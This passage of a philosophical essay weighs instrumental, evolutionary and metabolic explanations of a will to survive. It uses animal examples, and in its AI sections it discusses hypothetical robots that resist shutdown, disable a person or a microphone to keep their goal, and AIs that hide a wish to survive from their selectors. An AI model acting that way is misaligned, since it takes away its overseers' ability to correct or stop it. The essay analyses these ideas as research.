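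Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a particular agent by shuffling its goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. We can write down a version of his values with the two swapped, but that doesn't show he could easily have had those values, and listing more crimes he might commit doesn't make it any likelier. The same is true of a machine that learns its goals from experience, as he did. This seems right, and it limits the theorem to what we should expect when we know nothing about where an agent's goals came from.

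### Wanting the button pressed

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent with a shutdown button rather than counting goals. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. These options change only the probability that someone presses the button, not what happens afterwards if someone does or if no one does.

Suppose the robot's off button has a 0.5 probability of being pressed if the robot leaves it alone, 0.1 if the robot tries to prevent a press and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. The robot will finish ten jobs if it stays on, and a worse replacement will finish four if it is switched off. The expected number of finished jobs is then 7 if the robot leaves the button alone, 9.4 if it tries to prevent a press and 4.6 if it tries to cause one, so it tries to prevent a press. If the replacement would finish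 twelve jobs, the expected numbers are 11, 10.2 and 11.8, so the robot tries to get itself switched off.

Thornley proves that this pattern holds without such numbers. An agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the outcome in which someone presses it will try to cause a press. He assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent and don't change with the menu of options, that it prefers higher chances of better outcomes, and that it plans by predicting its own later choices. He also assumes that it doesn't mind interfering with the button as such.

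The theorem does not favour survival, because it shows that an agent with a preference between two outcomes will act on it, whichever outcome it prefers. Thornley's further results matter as much for the instrumental view. One suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one outcome to the other, so few will be indifferent to the button. Another shows that patient agents will give something up now to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will give up more. Whether engineers could build a useful agent that breaks one of his conditions is a question about idealised agents in general.

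In a second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that Thornley has left out the person who wants the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog picks something up on a walk and would rather eat it than not, but he drops it when Thorstad tells him to. Once he has heard the order, he prefers obeying to eating. A machine could likewise prefer to stay on until someone asks it to shut down. It might conclude from the request that carrying on would turn out badly, or it might care about doing what people ask.

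Neither possibility contradicts the theorem. If the request persuades a machine, the machine now prefers being off, and Thornley's result implies that it will help bring this about. A machine that cares about obeying is reluctant to interfere with the button, so it fails one of the theorem's conditions. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train this reluctance into an agent. Thorstad replies that it would need special training only if the agent were otherwise inclined to ignore such requests. They disagree about which machines people will build, which the theorem can't settle.

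### Desires at random

Gallow asks the same question as Turner and colleagues and gets a different answer. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents her desires by giving each way the world could go a number for how well it would satisfy her. He draws the numbers independently and at random, without favouring any world, and with high and low values equally likely. He then assumes she is perfectly rational and asks what she will do.

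He proves that, for any choice between two options, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. This is because each set of desires she could have has an equally likely mirror image, in which every world that was better than average is worse than average by the same amount. The mirror image reverses her preference between the two options. So if only one option keeps her alive, there is an even chance that she prefers it.

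This argument's weak point is that it treats survival as a gamble whose results are fixed in advance. If staying on simply meant that ten more jobs got done, the robot that wants jobs finished would want to stay on, and a robot that wants them left unfinished would want to be switched off. But a robot that stays on also decides what to do next, so the second robot could do no work, or get in the replacement's way. Surviving can therefore be useful to both robots, although they want opposite things.

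Gallow treats later choices separately and does find a bias there. Suppose there are five prizes, and Sia can either take today's, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. She should take the first prize only if she likes it better than the other four. If her desires for the prizes are random in the same way, the probability of that is one in five, so she will probably wait. Gallow concludes that random desires favour choices that leave more choices for later, which is close to what Turner and colleagues found.

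He denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival, and gives an example with Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which guarantees her survival and ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. With three rounds on offer, she has four possible plans: take the safe option at once, take it after one round, take it after two, or play all three. Three of the four plans begin with roulette, so if she is equally likely to adopt any of them, she will probably play.

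The example works because the safe option leaves her alive with nothing more to decide. Most machines, by contrast, can make further choices only if they are left on. In those cases, Gallow's own result implies that an agent with random desires is more likely than not to stay on, other things being equal. He is right that this depends on the situation, but he cannot say how common each kind of situation is. He also finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance, and points out that the survival of a novel and disruptive agent might leave more to chance than its end.

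### Keeping the goal

An agent that survives but changes its goal will do little to achieve the old one. The instrumental reason to survive therefore usually goes with a reason to keep the same goal, and Gallow finds that random desires favour keeping it in many decisions. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goal. Suppose the robot gives up its goal of finishing jobs. On their argument, it is never irrational about means and ends, because it has not failed to pursue the goal before the change and no longer has that goal afterwards.

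They dispute the claim that an agent has reason to preserve its goals, but a similar argument would seem to apply to survival, since a robot that is off also has no goals to fail at. If that argument worked, a robot that wanted jobs finished could switch itself off with ten jobs left without making a mistake.

Defenders reply that when the robot considers switching itself off, it still has the goal of finishing its jobs, and it predicts that fewer will be finished if it does. A system that picks actions by their predicted effect on finished jobs will therefore not switch itself off. For the same reason, it will not give up its goal. One commenter on the LessWrong forum, replying under *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, suspects that the dispute is only about the word "goal". The commenter has in mind agents that care about a result as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Such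 an agent would not agree to stop caring, whether or not agreeing would break a rule of rationality. Southan and colleagues may be right about what rationality requires, but the instrumental view is a prediction about behaviour, and it requires only that agents are reliably guided by the goals they have when they choose.

### More than one goal

Nearly all of the calculations above give the robot a single goal. Thorstad points out that an artificial agent may have many goals, and that something can serve one of them without serving the whole set. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

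To give the robot such a scruple, suppose its owner has asked it to stay away from the charger, and it dislikes disobeying as much as losing *c* jobs. Recharging is now worth *V* − *c*, which is better than carrying on only when *V* is greater than 2 + 2*c*. If disobeying is as bad as losing 50 jobs, the robot will disobey to survive only when it has more than 102 jobs ahead of it.

A defender can reply that the robot still has a reason to survive, but other reasons outweigh it. With enough work ahead, the reason to survive would outweigh the others, unless the robot would not disobey for any number of jobs. Having several goals can also add reasons to survive, because a robot that wants to be helpful tomorrow has to be running tomorrow. This is all true, but it makes the prediction much weaker, because what the robot does depends on what else it wants and how much. Thorstad objects that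 the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't provide that information.

Much of his case is against a stronger claim, that artificial agents would seek power to the point of catastrophe for humanity. An agent can preserve itself without going that far, as a robot would if it went to its charger against instructions. So his objections are weaker against the modest claim that goals often give agents some reason to survive than against the alarming conclusions people draw from it.

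### Fetching the coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in 2019 that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line Thornley quotes. He also publicly debated the subject with LeCun that year. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026), a journalist asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to found modern AI, whether the language model Claude has a survival instinct. Hinton answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Even if nobody gives it the goal of surviving, he said, "it will derive this goal".

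Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that this argument is very old and rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works. If you ask a person for a cup of coffee, she said, they don't start gathering all the world's resources and making sure nobody can stop them.

Hinton's "any" is too strong. A robot with one job left, or with an equally good replacement, can correctly conclude that it doesn't need to survive, however intelligent it is. But Mitchell's example is about extreme measures. For a cup of coffee, the instrumental view predicts only easy precautions, such as looking both ways before crossing the road to the café, and people do take those.

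People are also an awkward test case for either side, because they have many goals and already want to stay alive. Someone crossing the road to buy coffee would look both ways even if they had just remembered that the café was shut, so their caution can't show whether wanting coffee would have been enough to make them careful.

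## The case that only natural selection produces a will to survive

On the evolutionary view, people look both ways before crossing a street because careful ancestors left more children than careless ones. The view claims both that natural selection installs self-preservation and that nothing else would. People who have defended one of these claims often write as if they had defended both. Biologists have a great deal of evidence for the first claim, but it can't establish the second, because evidence about how evolved organisms acquired self-preservation doesn't show whether something else would also produce it.

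If natural selection produced the will to survive, an animal's efforts to stay alive should vary with how much its survival adds to reproduction, and in some circumstances they should disappear. A drive to survive that came only from the ability to predict would not obviously follow that pattern.

### What a parent's survival is worth

Suppose a plant produces 200 seeds a year. Each seed has a 0.01 chance of becoming an adult by the following year, and the parent has a 0.5 chance of surviving until then. A year later there will be, on average, 200 × 0.01 + 0.5 = 2.5 plants, counting the parent. A rival that puts all its resources into seeds and then dies would need 250 seeds to match that (250 × 0.01 = 2.5), 50 more than the first plant.

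Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, gave the general condition. Breeding once and dying beats breeding every year when

extra offspring > *P*/*C*,

where *P* is the chance that an adult survives the year and *C* is the chance that a newborn does. With *P* at 0.5 and *C* at 0.01, the break-even point is the 50 extra seeds of the example. If *C* rises to 0.5, it falls to a single extra offspring. The ecologist Lamont Cole had earlier calculated that one extra offspring, enough to replace the parent, would always make up for dying. That left him with a puzzle, which *The continuum between semelparity and iteroparity* describes: why do so many organisms bother to survive and breed again? The answer is that newborns usually survive much less well than adults, so one newborn is a poor replacement for a parent.

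Young (1990), in *Evolution of semelparity in Mount Kenya lobelias*, tested a version of this on two species of giant lobelia, which take an estimated 40 to 60 years to reach flowering size. One species flowers once and dies, and grows on dry, rocky slopes. The other prefers wetter ground and flowers repeatedly. Since these plants wait years between flowerings, Young used a formula that allows for the gap. In a population of steady size, a plant that flowers once must set

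1/(1 − *P*^*Z*)

times as many seeds per flowering as one that flowers every *Z* years.

Young followed plants of the repeat-flowering species for eight years. In a wetter plot, adults had a 0.988 chance of surviving each year and flowered about every 7.2 years. In a drier plot, the figures were 0.984 and 13.9 years. By the formula, a plant flowering only once would need about 12 times as many seeds to break even in the wetter plot, but only about 5 times as many in the drier one. Young found that the species that dies after flowering produced only two or three times as many seeds, so repeated flowering should be the better strategy in both plots, and the repeat-flowering species does grow in both. Young concluded that on drier ground the plants flower so rarely, and so many die between flowerings, that producing one huge crop of seeds becomes the better strategy.

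Lobelias don't predict anything, as far as anyone knows. But the same arithmetic applies to animals that do.

### Salmon, honeybees and redback spiders

Pacific salmon hatch in fresh water, grow up at sea and swim back upriver to spawn, sometimes over thousands of kilometres. In five North American species, the females then die, as do the males in most populations. *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* (Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, 2026) describes this as programmed death, in which the stress hormone cortisol plays a part, rather than simple exhaustion. These salmon use more than 70 per cent of their energy reserves on breeding, while relatives that can breed again use less than 60 per cent.

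The journey accounts for the difference. A salmon that saved some energy would probably not survive to make the trip again, so its *P* is low however careful it is, and a few more eggs are worth more than a small chance of breeding again. Related freshwater species that travel only short distances to spawn tend to breed repeatedly, which supports this explanation.

Male antechinuses, which are small Australian marsupials, give clearer evidence about behaviour than a fish's hormonal collapse does. During their one mating season they search for females and mate for hours at a time without eating or sleeping, and every male dies within a few weeks. Castrated males can survive. Females, which share the males' nests, can live to breed a second year. A male and a female presumably predict their surroundings about equally well, yet only the female goes on looking after herself. A supporter of the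 predictive view could answer that the two sexes have different built-in expectations, but would then need selection to explain the difference.

Honeybees show that natural selection depends on more than an animal's own offspring. A worker that stings a mammal can't pull her barbed sting out of its skin, and she dies. *Queens stay, workers leave* reports that the queen's sting has smaller barbs and that she could in principle use it repeatedly. According to *Appetite for self-destruction*, leaving the sting behind delivers more venom and releases a scent that alarms other bees, and the sting can keep pulsing long after the attack.

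Workers typically have no young of their own, so selection acts on their behaviour through relatives, which carry many of the same genes. An animal's inclusive fitness is its own reproduction plus its effect on the reproduction of each relative, weighted by relatedness. *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Suicide* reports a formula by de Catanzaro that uses this idea to predict self-preservation. The formula starts with the number of offspring an animal can still expect to have, then adds the difference its continued life makes to each relative's expected offspring, multiplied by their relatedness. The higher the total, the more strongly selection should favour self-preservation.

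In an invented example, an animal can expect one more offspring, but its survival would leave each of two full siblings with 1.5 fewer. Full siblings usually have a relatedness of 0.5, so the total is 1 − 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.5, and selection would favour genes that led the animal to give up its life. This total describes which genes spread, not what a life is worth. For a worker bee, the term for her own offspring is close to zero, and she lives in a nest full of relatives. A queen's total is very large because she lays the eggs.

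The male redback, an Australian widow spider, sacrifices himself for his own offspring. While mating, he somersaults so that his abdomen lands on the female's fangs, and she often eats him. *Venom and Social Behavior* explains that this makes mating last longer, which increases his share of the young. He also gives up little by dying, because males have trouble finding a second mate and may die looking for one.

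The katipo, a closely related spider, does not do this. Uludağ, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) crossed the two species and found signs that the difference has a simple genetic basis (*Crossing experiments suggest a simple genetic basis of complex male self-sacrifice phenotypes*). Brown widow males also somersault, but *Alternative mating tactics in brown widow spiders* reports that they do so with adult females and not with females one moult short of adulthood.

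These animals are unusual. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez found reports of breeding once and dying in only about 5,000 of the million named animal species, or 0.5 per cent. Most animals can do more for their genes by staying alive, and they try to do so. The exceptions occur, as expected, where staying alive would do less for an animal's genes than breeding once and dying. This is very good evidence that selection produces self-preservation and also sets its strength.

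### Intelligence without an instinct

The claim that only natural selection would produce self-preservation has much less support. Zador and LeCun, in Scientific American, compare intelligence to horns. Both can help an animal survive, but horns don't give it goals, and on their account intelligence doesn't either. Selection gave animals the goals of survival and reproduction, as instincts.

The animal evidence for this case is mostly about dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live largely alone, so intelligent animals don't necessarily seek power. But elephants and orangutans still avoid danger. Every intelligent animal studied so far evolved by natural selection, so comparing them can't show what intelligence would be like without it.

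Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to neuroscience, argues instead from the structure of the brain. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, he says that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, learns a model of the world and uses it like a map. A map can show the way to a place, but it gives no reason to go there. In his example, older parts of the brain signal hunger, and the neocortex identifies two places to find food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The neocortex has no preference between them, but the older parts react to the tigers and rule out the field. *Nothing to worry about in AGI* reports his conclusion that machines will have only the brain that people give them, and that people have no use for the ancient part that produces the fear of death.

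If Hawkins is right, the neocortex is strong evidence against the predictive view, because it is one of biology's best examples of a predictive system and on his account would have no interest in its own survival. His division of the brain into old and new parts simplifies the anatomy, since birds and reptiles have a counterpart to the neocortex. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, accepts a version of the division, between a part of the brain that learns from scratch and a part that steers it. In a review of Hawkins's book, he also agrees that intelligence and goals are separate.

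Byrnes's objection concerns machines that have been given a job. Hawkins himself says that nobody would send construction robots to Mars to lie in the sun all day, so they would need some counterpart to the older brain, a part that judges plans. Suppose this part accepts only plans that end with coffee. The robot sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead and predicts that once it hears the order, it will never fetch the coffee, so the judging part rejects that future. The learning part then generates a plan to switch off the microphone, which the judging part accepts because it ends with coffee.

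Nobody gave this robot a fear of death or a wish to protect its goal. Byrnes thinks a robot might try to stay alive for the same sort of reason. He agrees that a goal that included doing what its owner wants would avoid the problem, but he says nobody yet knows how to install such a goal reliably. He also suspects that a neocortex with no rewards wouldn't be much use on hard problems, because it would struggle to learn which lines of thought to pursue.

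Hawkins's argument therefore supports only a narrower claim than the one he makes, that a predictive model with nothing to steer it may well have no drive to survive. But a machine doesn't need an ancient, death-fearing brain to acquire that drive. Almost any part that judges plans by their distant results could produce it, and an engineer can build such a part.

### Russell, LeCun and the coffee robot

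LeCun had already faced this objection in 2019, when he posted the Scientific American article on Facebook and Stuart Russell replied with the instrumental argument as a toy problem. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. If the chance were 0.01, pressing it would raise the robot's chance of success from 0.99 to 1. Russell pointed out that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct to do this.

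LeCun replied, "Once the robot has brought you coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears," and said you can then turn it off. He added that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, and he compared this to building cars without brakes. In the toy problem, a suitable safeguard would be a term in the robot's objective that made disabling a person count as a loss of more than a hundredth of a coffee, so that the robot would leave the button alone.

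Zador objected that switching off the human would be the best plan only in contrived circumstances, since real people would retaliate. That is a fair point about how far a robot would go to stay on, but it doesn't affect whether the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off.

In his first reply, LeCun effectively gave up the claim that only natural selection produces self-preservation. An instinct that disappears when the coffee arrives must have been there beforehand, and natural selection didn't put it there. He was describing the instrumental view, and he correctly added that an instrumental reason to survive ends when the job is done. He and Russell still disagreed about whether engineers could be relied on to include safeguards. LeCun cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier, as an example of people correcting a bad objective. Russell took the same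 example as proof that people give powerful systems bad objectives in the first place.

LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives. Otherwise, he asked, why don't orangutans dominate each other? This example is again about dominance rather than survival. An instrumental goal can be as strong as the final goal that depends on it, so a robot with a thousand jobs ahead might go to great lengths to stay on. But the goal of staying on is easier to remove than a hardwired fear of death, because it depends on the jobs.

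### Goals that end at the off switch

In his 2026 essay for Human Progress, Boudry says the instrumental argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". Animals have goals that persist from one situation to the next, such as food, safety and status, because those goals helped their ancestors to reproduce. A chess program's goal goes no further than the game, or even a single move, and no chess program resists a reboot when it is about to checkmate its opponent.

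This is a good answer to Omohundro's chess-playing machine, at least for existing chess programs. These programs represent pieces and squares, not their own power supply. But a household robot would need information about its battery.

For more capable systems, Boudry recommends goals that are conditional and limited in time, so that a system pursues its objective only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. He would also consider a rule that sets the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way.

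With the condition "only while it is running" added to its goal, the robot with the low battery and ten jobs ahead would still go to the charger, because it can finish jobs only while it is running anyway. Limiting the goal to today's jobs would change the result, because tomorrow's jobs would no longer count. A strong enough preference for obeying instructions would also change it. Boudry's advice is sensible if it means limits like these, but engineers would have to get the details right.

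The advice also assumes that a badly chosen goal could make a machine resist shutdown without natural selection. Near the end of the essay, Boudry writes that a robust drive for self-preservation "emerges only under specific conditions". This claim is much easier to defend than the claim that only selection produces such a drive. Most supporters of the instrumental view could agree with it, though they would differ over how common the conditions are.

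### Whether AI systems already undergo selection

Zador, LeCun and Boudry are all somewhat reassured that AI systems did not evolve, but Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that they are evolving now. Lewontin's conditions don't require DNA or even living things. AI agents differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and some designs spread while people abandon others. Hendrycks adds that this evolution could be extremely fast because a generation of software can take minutes.

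He imagines two AIs, one easy to turn off and one so involved in daily operations that turning it off would be inconvenient. People are more likely to turn off the first, so the second is more likely to remain and influence what comes next. Neither AI has to want anything for this to happen. If it happens repeatedly, the remaining AIs will be hard to turn off, as if they had been trying to survive. This would be self-preservation in the sense used here if the AI's own behaviour made it hard to remove.

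Hendrycks overstates this, though, when he writes that an AI that doesn't preserve itself will "by definition" be less likely to propagate. Lasting and spreading are different, as the lobelias show. If copying software takes few resources and nearly every copy works, *C* is close to 1, and *P*/*C* can't be much above 1. On that admittedly rough comparison, a design that gained two extra copies a year by being easy to switch off would outcompete a design that lasted forever. His own example of web browsers also supports this. Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer, which gave it an advantage, but people moved to better browsers anyway, and Microsoft released its final version in 2022.

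Boudry and Friederich make a different objection. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and it has mostly produced meek and obedient animals. A dog that attacks people is likely to be put down before it can have puppies. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, but Hendrycks draws his conclusions about selfishness from cases in which nobody does. Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems meet that standard because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release.

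Boudry and Friederich point out that a domesticated animal or AI system can still be dangerous. People breed some dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for killing. But even an army has no use for a weapon that resists being switched off. Boudry and Friederich also reply to the worry that commercial competition will undo this domestication. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash.

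That example is weaker than it looks, because a plane crash is obvious and unwanted, while an assistant that gradually becomes impossible to do without looks like a successful product. Its maker would have little reason to breed the trait out and some reason to encourage it. Human selectors can protect themselves only against traits that they notice and dislike. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters".

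A related objection is that an AI that already wanted to survive might work out what its selectors were looking for and behave well until they released it. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the selfishness it was supposed to explain. Their answer works against an argument from selection alone, but not against someone who also accepts the instrumental view. An AI with a goal about the future could want to survive to achieve it, and selection could then favour the AIs that best hid their wish to survive.

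After thousands of years of domestication, cattle, sheep and pigs still resist slaughter, as Boudry concedes in a summary of his work with Friederich. But farmers never had much reason to breed out the survival instinct, because they needed animals that would feed themselves and stay out of trouble until they were killed. Farmers also started with wild animals that already had the instinct, and an engineer may not have to start with anything like it.

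### What selection has to reward

Boudry and Friederich would expect AI systems to become much as Hendrycks fears if the systems copied themselves with variations, without human supervision, and competed for computers and money. They call this "going feral", like a farm animal that escapes and breeds on its own. Systems that were hard to remove would leave more copies, and no breeder would discard them. Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection, so even escaping human control would not guarantee this result.

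Self-preservation, then, depends on which individuals get copied. The factory in the low-battery example copies whichever robots are still running at the end of each month. Suppose it starts with equal numbers of cautious robots, which recharge early, and bold ones, which work until the last moment. Each month, 90 per cent of the cautious robots and 60 per cent of the bold ones are still running. If the factory replaces the stopped robots with copies of each type in proportion to the numbers still running, the cautious ones make up 60 per cent of the total after one month and about 98 per cent after ten. This kind of selection would favour self-preservation even if the robots predicted nothing.

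Now suppose the factory stores a copy of every control program and uses the number of jobs each kind of robot finished to decide how many of that kind to build. Say the bold robots average twelve jobs a month, even counting the ones that break down, and the cautious ones average nine. Losing a robot no longer means losing its program, so its survival matters only for the work it does. After ten months, about 95 per cent of the robots are bold. Selection has weakened self-preservation, much as it did in the salmon, because individuals that put less into their own survival leave more copies.

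The managers could also copy the robots that keep their batteries charged and scrap the program of any robot that dodges its off switch. Both behaviors help a robot keep running, but the first would make it more likely to be copied and the second less likely. If the managers could spot every dodge, they would end up with robots that rarely ran out of power and let anyone switch them off.

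## The case that survival matters only to bodies that rebuild themselves

If one of the factory's robots ran out of power, it would stand where it stopped until somebody recharged it. A mouse that runs out of food dies within days, and no later meal will revive it. On the metabolic view, this difference is why survival matters to the mouse and not to the robot. Supporters accept that both might predict well and that people could breed either for caution, but they think only the mouse has anything of its own to protect.

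### Cells that make themselves

The idea goes back to two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who coined the word "autopoiesis" (from the Greek for "self-making") to describe what a cell does. A cell takes in food and turns it into the molecules it is made of, including those of the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Those molecules then carry out the chemistry that makes more of them. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars but buys its machinery from other companies.

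According to Quanta Magazine, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo noticed a tension in this description in 2005. A cell has to be open to take in the matter and energy it needs to produce itself, but closed to stay distinct from its surroundings. A cell with a perfectly sealed membrane would starve, and one with no membrane would drift apart in the water. The cell therefore has to regulate what crosses its membrane, according to its needs and the conditions outside. Di Paolo regards this regulation as a rudimentary kind of agency, because some things are good for the cell and others bad.

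Nave, discussing the same work, explains that self-production (autopoiesis) sets only an all-or-nothing standard. A cell either keeps producing itself or it doesn't, so it could be alive by this standard without ever reacting to danger, even danger that was about to kill it. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, the ability to move away from conditions that threaten self-production and towards conditions that support it.

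### A control centre and a bacterium

Nave developed her version of the metabolic view in her doctoral thesis and then in her book *A Drive to Survive* (MIT Press, 2025). Her main example of a system to which survival does not matter is the control centre of Britain's National Grid. The centre, which is partly automatic, monitors millions of sensors and keeps five thousand miles of power lines at 400 kilovolts. AI systems forecast surges in demand and drops in wind and solar power so that it can act in advance. For example, before millions of people make their morning coffee, it can signal a power station in Snowdonia to release water stored near a mountain top.

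The centre also depends on its own success. It runs on electricity, and if it let the grid fail, its backup generators would keep it running only for a while. Its predictions and actions make its continued operation more likely, so it preserves itself, whether or not it cares about surviving.

But if the generators run dry, the centre's silicon and copper stay as they were, and it can carry on as before when the power returns. The bacteria on Nave's keyboard can't survive this way. A bacterium's membrane and enzymes, the proteins that speed up its chemical reactions, wear out, and only the chemistry that these parts make possible can replace them. Without food, that chemistry eventually stops and the bacterium falls apart for good. Both systems need ongoing activity to keep running, but the bacterium also needs it to maintain its parts. Supporters of the metabolic view call this precariousness.

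The contrast isn't quite this sharp, because microbiologists routinely freeze bacteria for years, stopping their chemistry, and revive them by warming them. Nave herself mentions seeds and animals in suspended animation as borderline cases of life. A defender of the contrast can reply that freezing stops decay as well as repair, and that decay continues at the temperatures where bacteria normally live. But computer chips also decay, only more slowly, so the important difference must be that a bacterium makes its own replacement parts, while engineers make the control centre's.

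### Constraint closure

Nave makes this difference precise with a theory by Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno. They call something a constraint if it channels a process and stays the same while the process lasts. The cylinder of a steam engine is a constraint: burning coal would release its energy without the cylinder, but the cylinder confines the steam so that the steam pushes a piston. An enzyme is also a constraint, because it makes a reaction run much faster and comes out unchanged.

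Over a longer period, though, the enzyme degrades, and the cell has to build another. This process has its own constraints, the ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions. Ribosomes also wear out and need replacing. The enzyme is therefore a fixed constraint during the reaction it speeds up, but a product of other processes over its lifetime.

A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on at least one other in the set, and at least one other depends on it. In a much simplified cell, ribosomes, enzymes and the membrane form a closed set, because ribosomes build enzymes, enzymes make the fatty molecules that repair the membrane, and the membrane holds in the materials for new ribosomes. Even the simplest microbes have several hundred reactions, but on this theory all the enzymes, ribosomes and membranes in a cell belong to a network of this kind. The network is closed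 in the sense that it maintains its own constraints, but it still needs energy and raw materials from outside.

Nave tests the definition on an imaginary machine. A digger cuts a channel down a hill, water runs down the channel and turns a wheel, and the wheel powers the digger. The channel keeps collapsing because the soil is poor, so the digger has to keep digging. The channel is precarious, and it enables the work that maintains it. But the arrangement doesn't maintain the wheel or the digger, which would both last without it, so the constraints are not closed.

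Candle flames and tornadoes fail the test for another reason. They need a constant flow of energy, as cells do, but Nave says they can't sustain the conditions that keep them going. A flame melts the wax it burns, but it can't replace that wax.

In a podcast interview (Brain Inspired, *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*, 2026), Nave discusses a solar-powered robot that uses its power to search for sunlight. If someone shut it in a dark cupboard, it would stop, but its body would still be there when they opened the door. The same is true of the robot with the low battery, which risks losing power for good only because nobody will come to restart it.

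### From needing to having a goal

None of this yet shows that a cell has a goal. Nave asks what it takes for something to act for a reason, rather than merely be described that way. A book, for example, doesn't keep still in order to escape notice, even if we could describe it as doing so. She answers that there must be something the system ought to do, and that it must be able to fail to do it. A river can't fail, because the laws of physics require whatever course it takes.

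A steam engine can break down, but it doesn't need to work in order to exist, and it could sit unused in a museum indefinitely. A cell must keep rebuilding itself or cease to exist, and it may fail. Nave concludes that the cell's own organisation sets the standard for its activity. Strong alcohol destroys an ordinary *E. coli* bacterium, so the bacterium ought to avoid it, whatever people want from bacteria. If engineers gave it genes that let it live in alcohol, it would no longer need to avoid alcohol, but it would still need to keep producing itself in one form or another.

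Nave adds that an organism powers its own activity. An engine's metal releases energy as it rusts, but the engine can't use that energy to mend itself. A starving animal breaks down its energy stores and then its muscles, and uses what it gets from them to keep the rest of its body going. In her view, this makes the organism both the reason for and the cause of its activity.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what a cell *must* do to keep existing to what it *ought* to do. The channel on the hillside lasts only if the digger keeps digging, but nobody thinks the channel has a goal. Nave can reply that every part of a cell depends on the cell's work, while the digger and the wheel would survive either way. This is a real difference, but it isn't obvious why complete dependence should turn a condition for existing into a goal.

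Nave has a better argument against people who think that goals are only a convenient way of talking. They say that a machine has a purpose because people have a purpose for it, but then they have to explain how people come to have purposes. That explanation could plausibly start with bodies that would fall apart without their own activity, although a supporter of the evolutionary view would start with selection instead.

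Nave thinks a bacterium probably can't care whether it succeeds in staying alive, but that, unlike the control centre, it has something it could in principle learn to care about. Having existence as a goal, in her sense, therefore requires much less than valuing survival as a person does.

Rider (2025), in *closure of constraints as a theoretical model*, defends the theory against counterexamples from the philosopher Justin Garson. Rider argues that we should judge the theory by how well it guides modelling in experiments, not by how well it explains those cases. That standard is reasonable for a scientific model but too low for Nave's conclusion. She claims that *only* systems with constraint closure have their own existence as a goal, and a single good counterexample would refute that.

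### What has to stay the same

Nave treats prediction as a means of survival. A predictive brain helps an animal avoid threats to its metabolism. Keeping surprisal low is often sensible, because an animal can't be sure that it would survive in new conditions and so does well to stay in conditions like those it has already survived. But she denies that survival consists in this sort of stability, which even a pendulum has.

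Living things also survive by changing. At some point an ancestor of today's *E. coli* acquired genes for digesting lactose, and a sugar that had been useless to it became food. In the interview, Nave says that a passage in the free energy literature is clearly wrong to equate abrupt transitions in an organism with its death. In her view, an organism continues as long as it produces itself without a break, however different it becomes. A caterpillar that turns into a butterfly has left most of its typical states behind, but it is still alive.

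*What Drives the Brain?* (Chollat-Namy and Montévil, 2025) describes Friston's reply to a related problem about the brain. Psychedelic drugs make brain activity more disordered, apparently the reverse of what the free energy principle requires, yet they seem to help some patients. Friston and the neuroscientist Robin Carhart-Harris argued in 2019 that the drugs loosen the brain's most general expectations, which lets it find a better model. On their account, free energy rises for a while, but the new model keeps it lower in the long run. A similar reply might apply to the caterpillar. Chollat-Namy and Montévil object that the theory assumes a fixed set of possible states, whereas living things develop in ways nobody could have listed beforehand.

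Nave considers Hohwy's the best defence of the predictive alternative. In her summary, each creature is defined by certain stable features and stops existing if it loses them. These features also set a standard that the creature can fail to meet. For example, someone could be wrong about the body temperature they need and die as a result. Hohwy and Nave therefore agree that a living thing can be wrong about what it needs to survive, but they disagree about whether it has to keep a set of features or keep rebuilding itself.

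The philosopher Matteo Colombo called Nave's book "a welcome intervention in this debate" in a review for the BJPS Review of Books that she quotes. She credits his earlier papers with helping her understand the free energy principle, so he already knew the subject when he read her criticisms of it.

### Self-maintenance and natural selection

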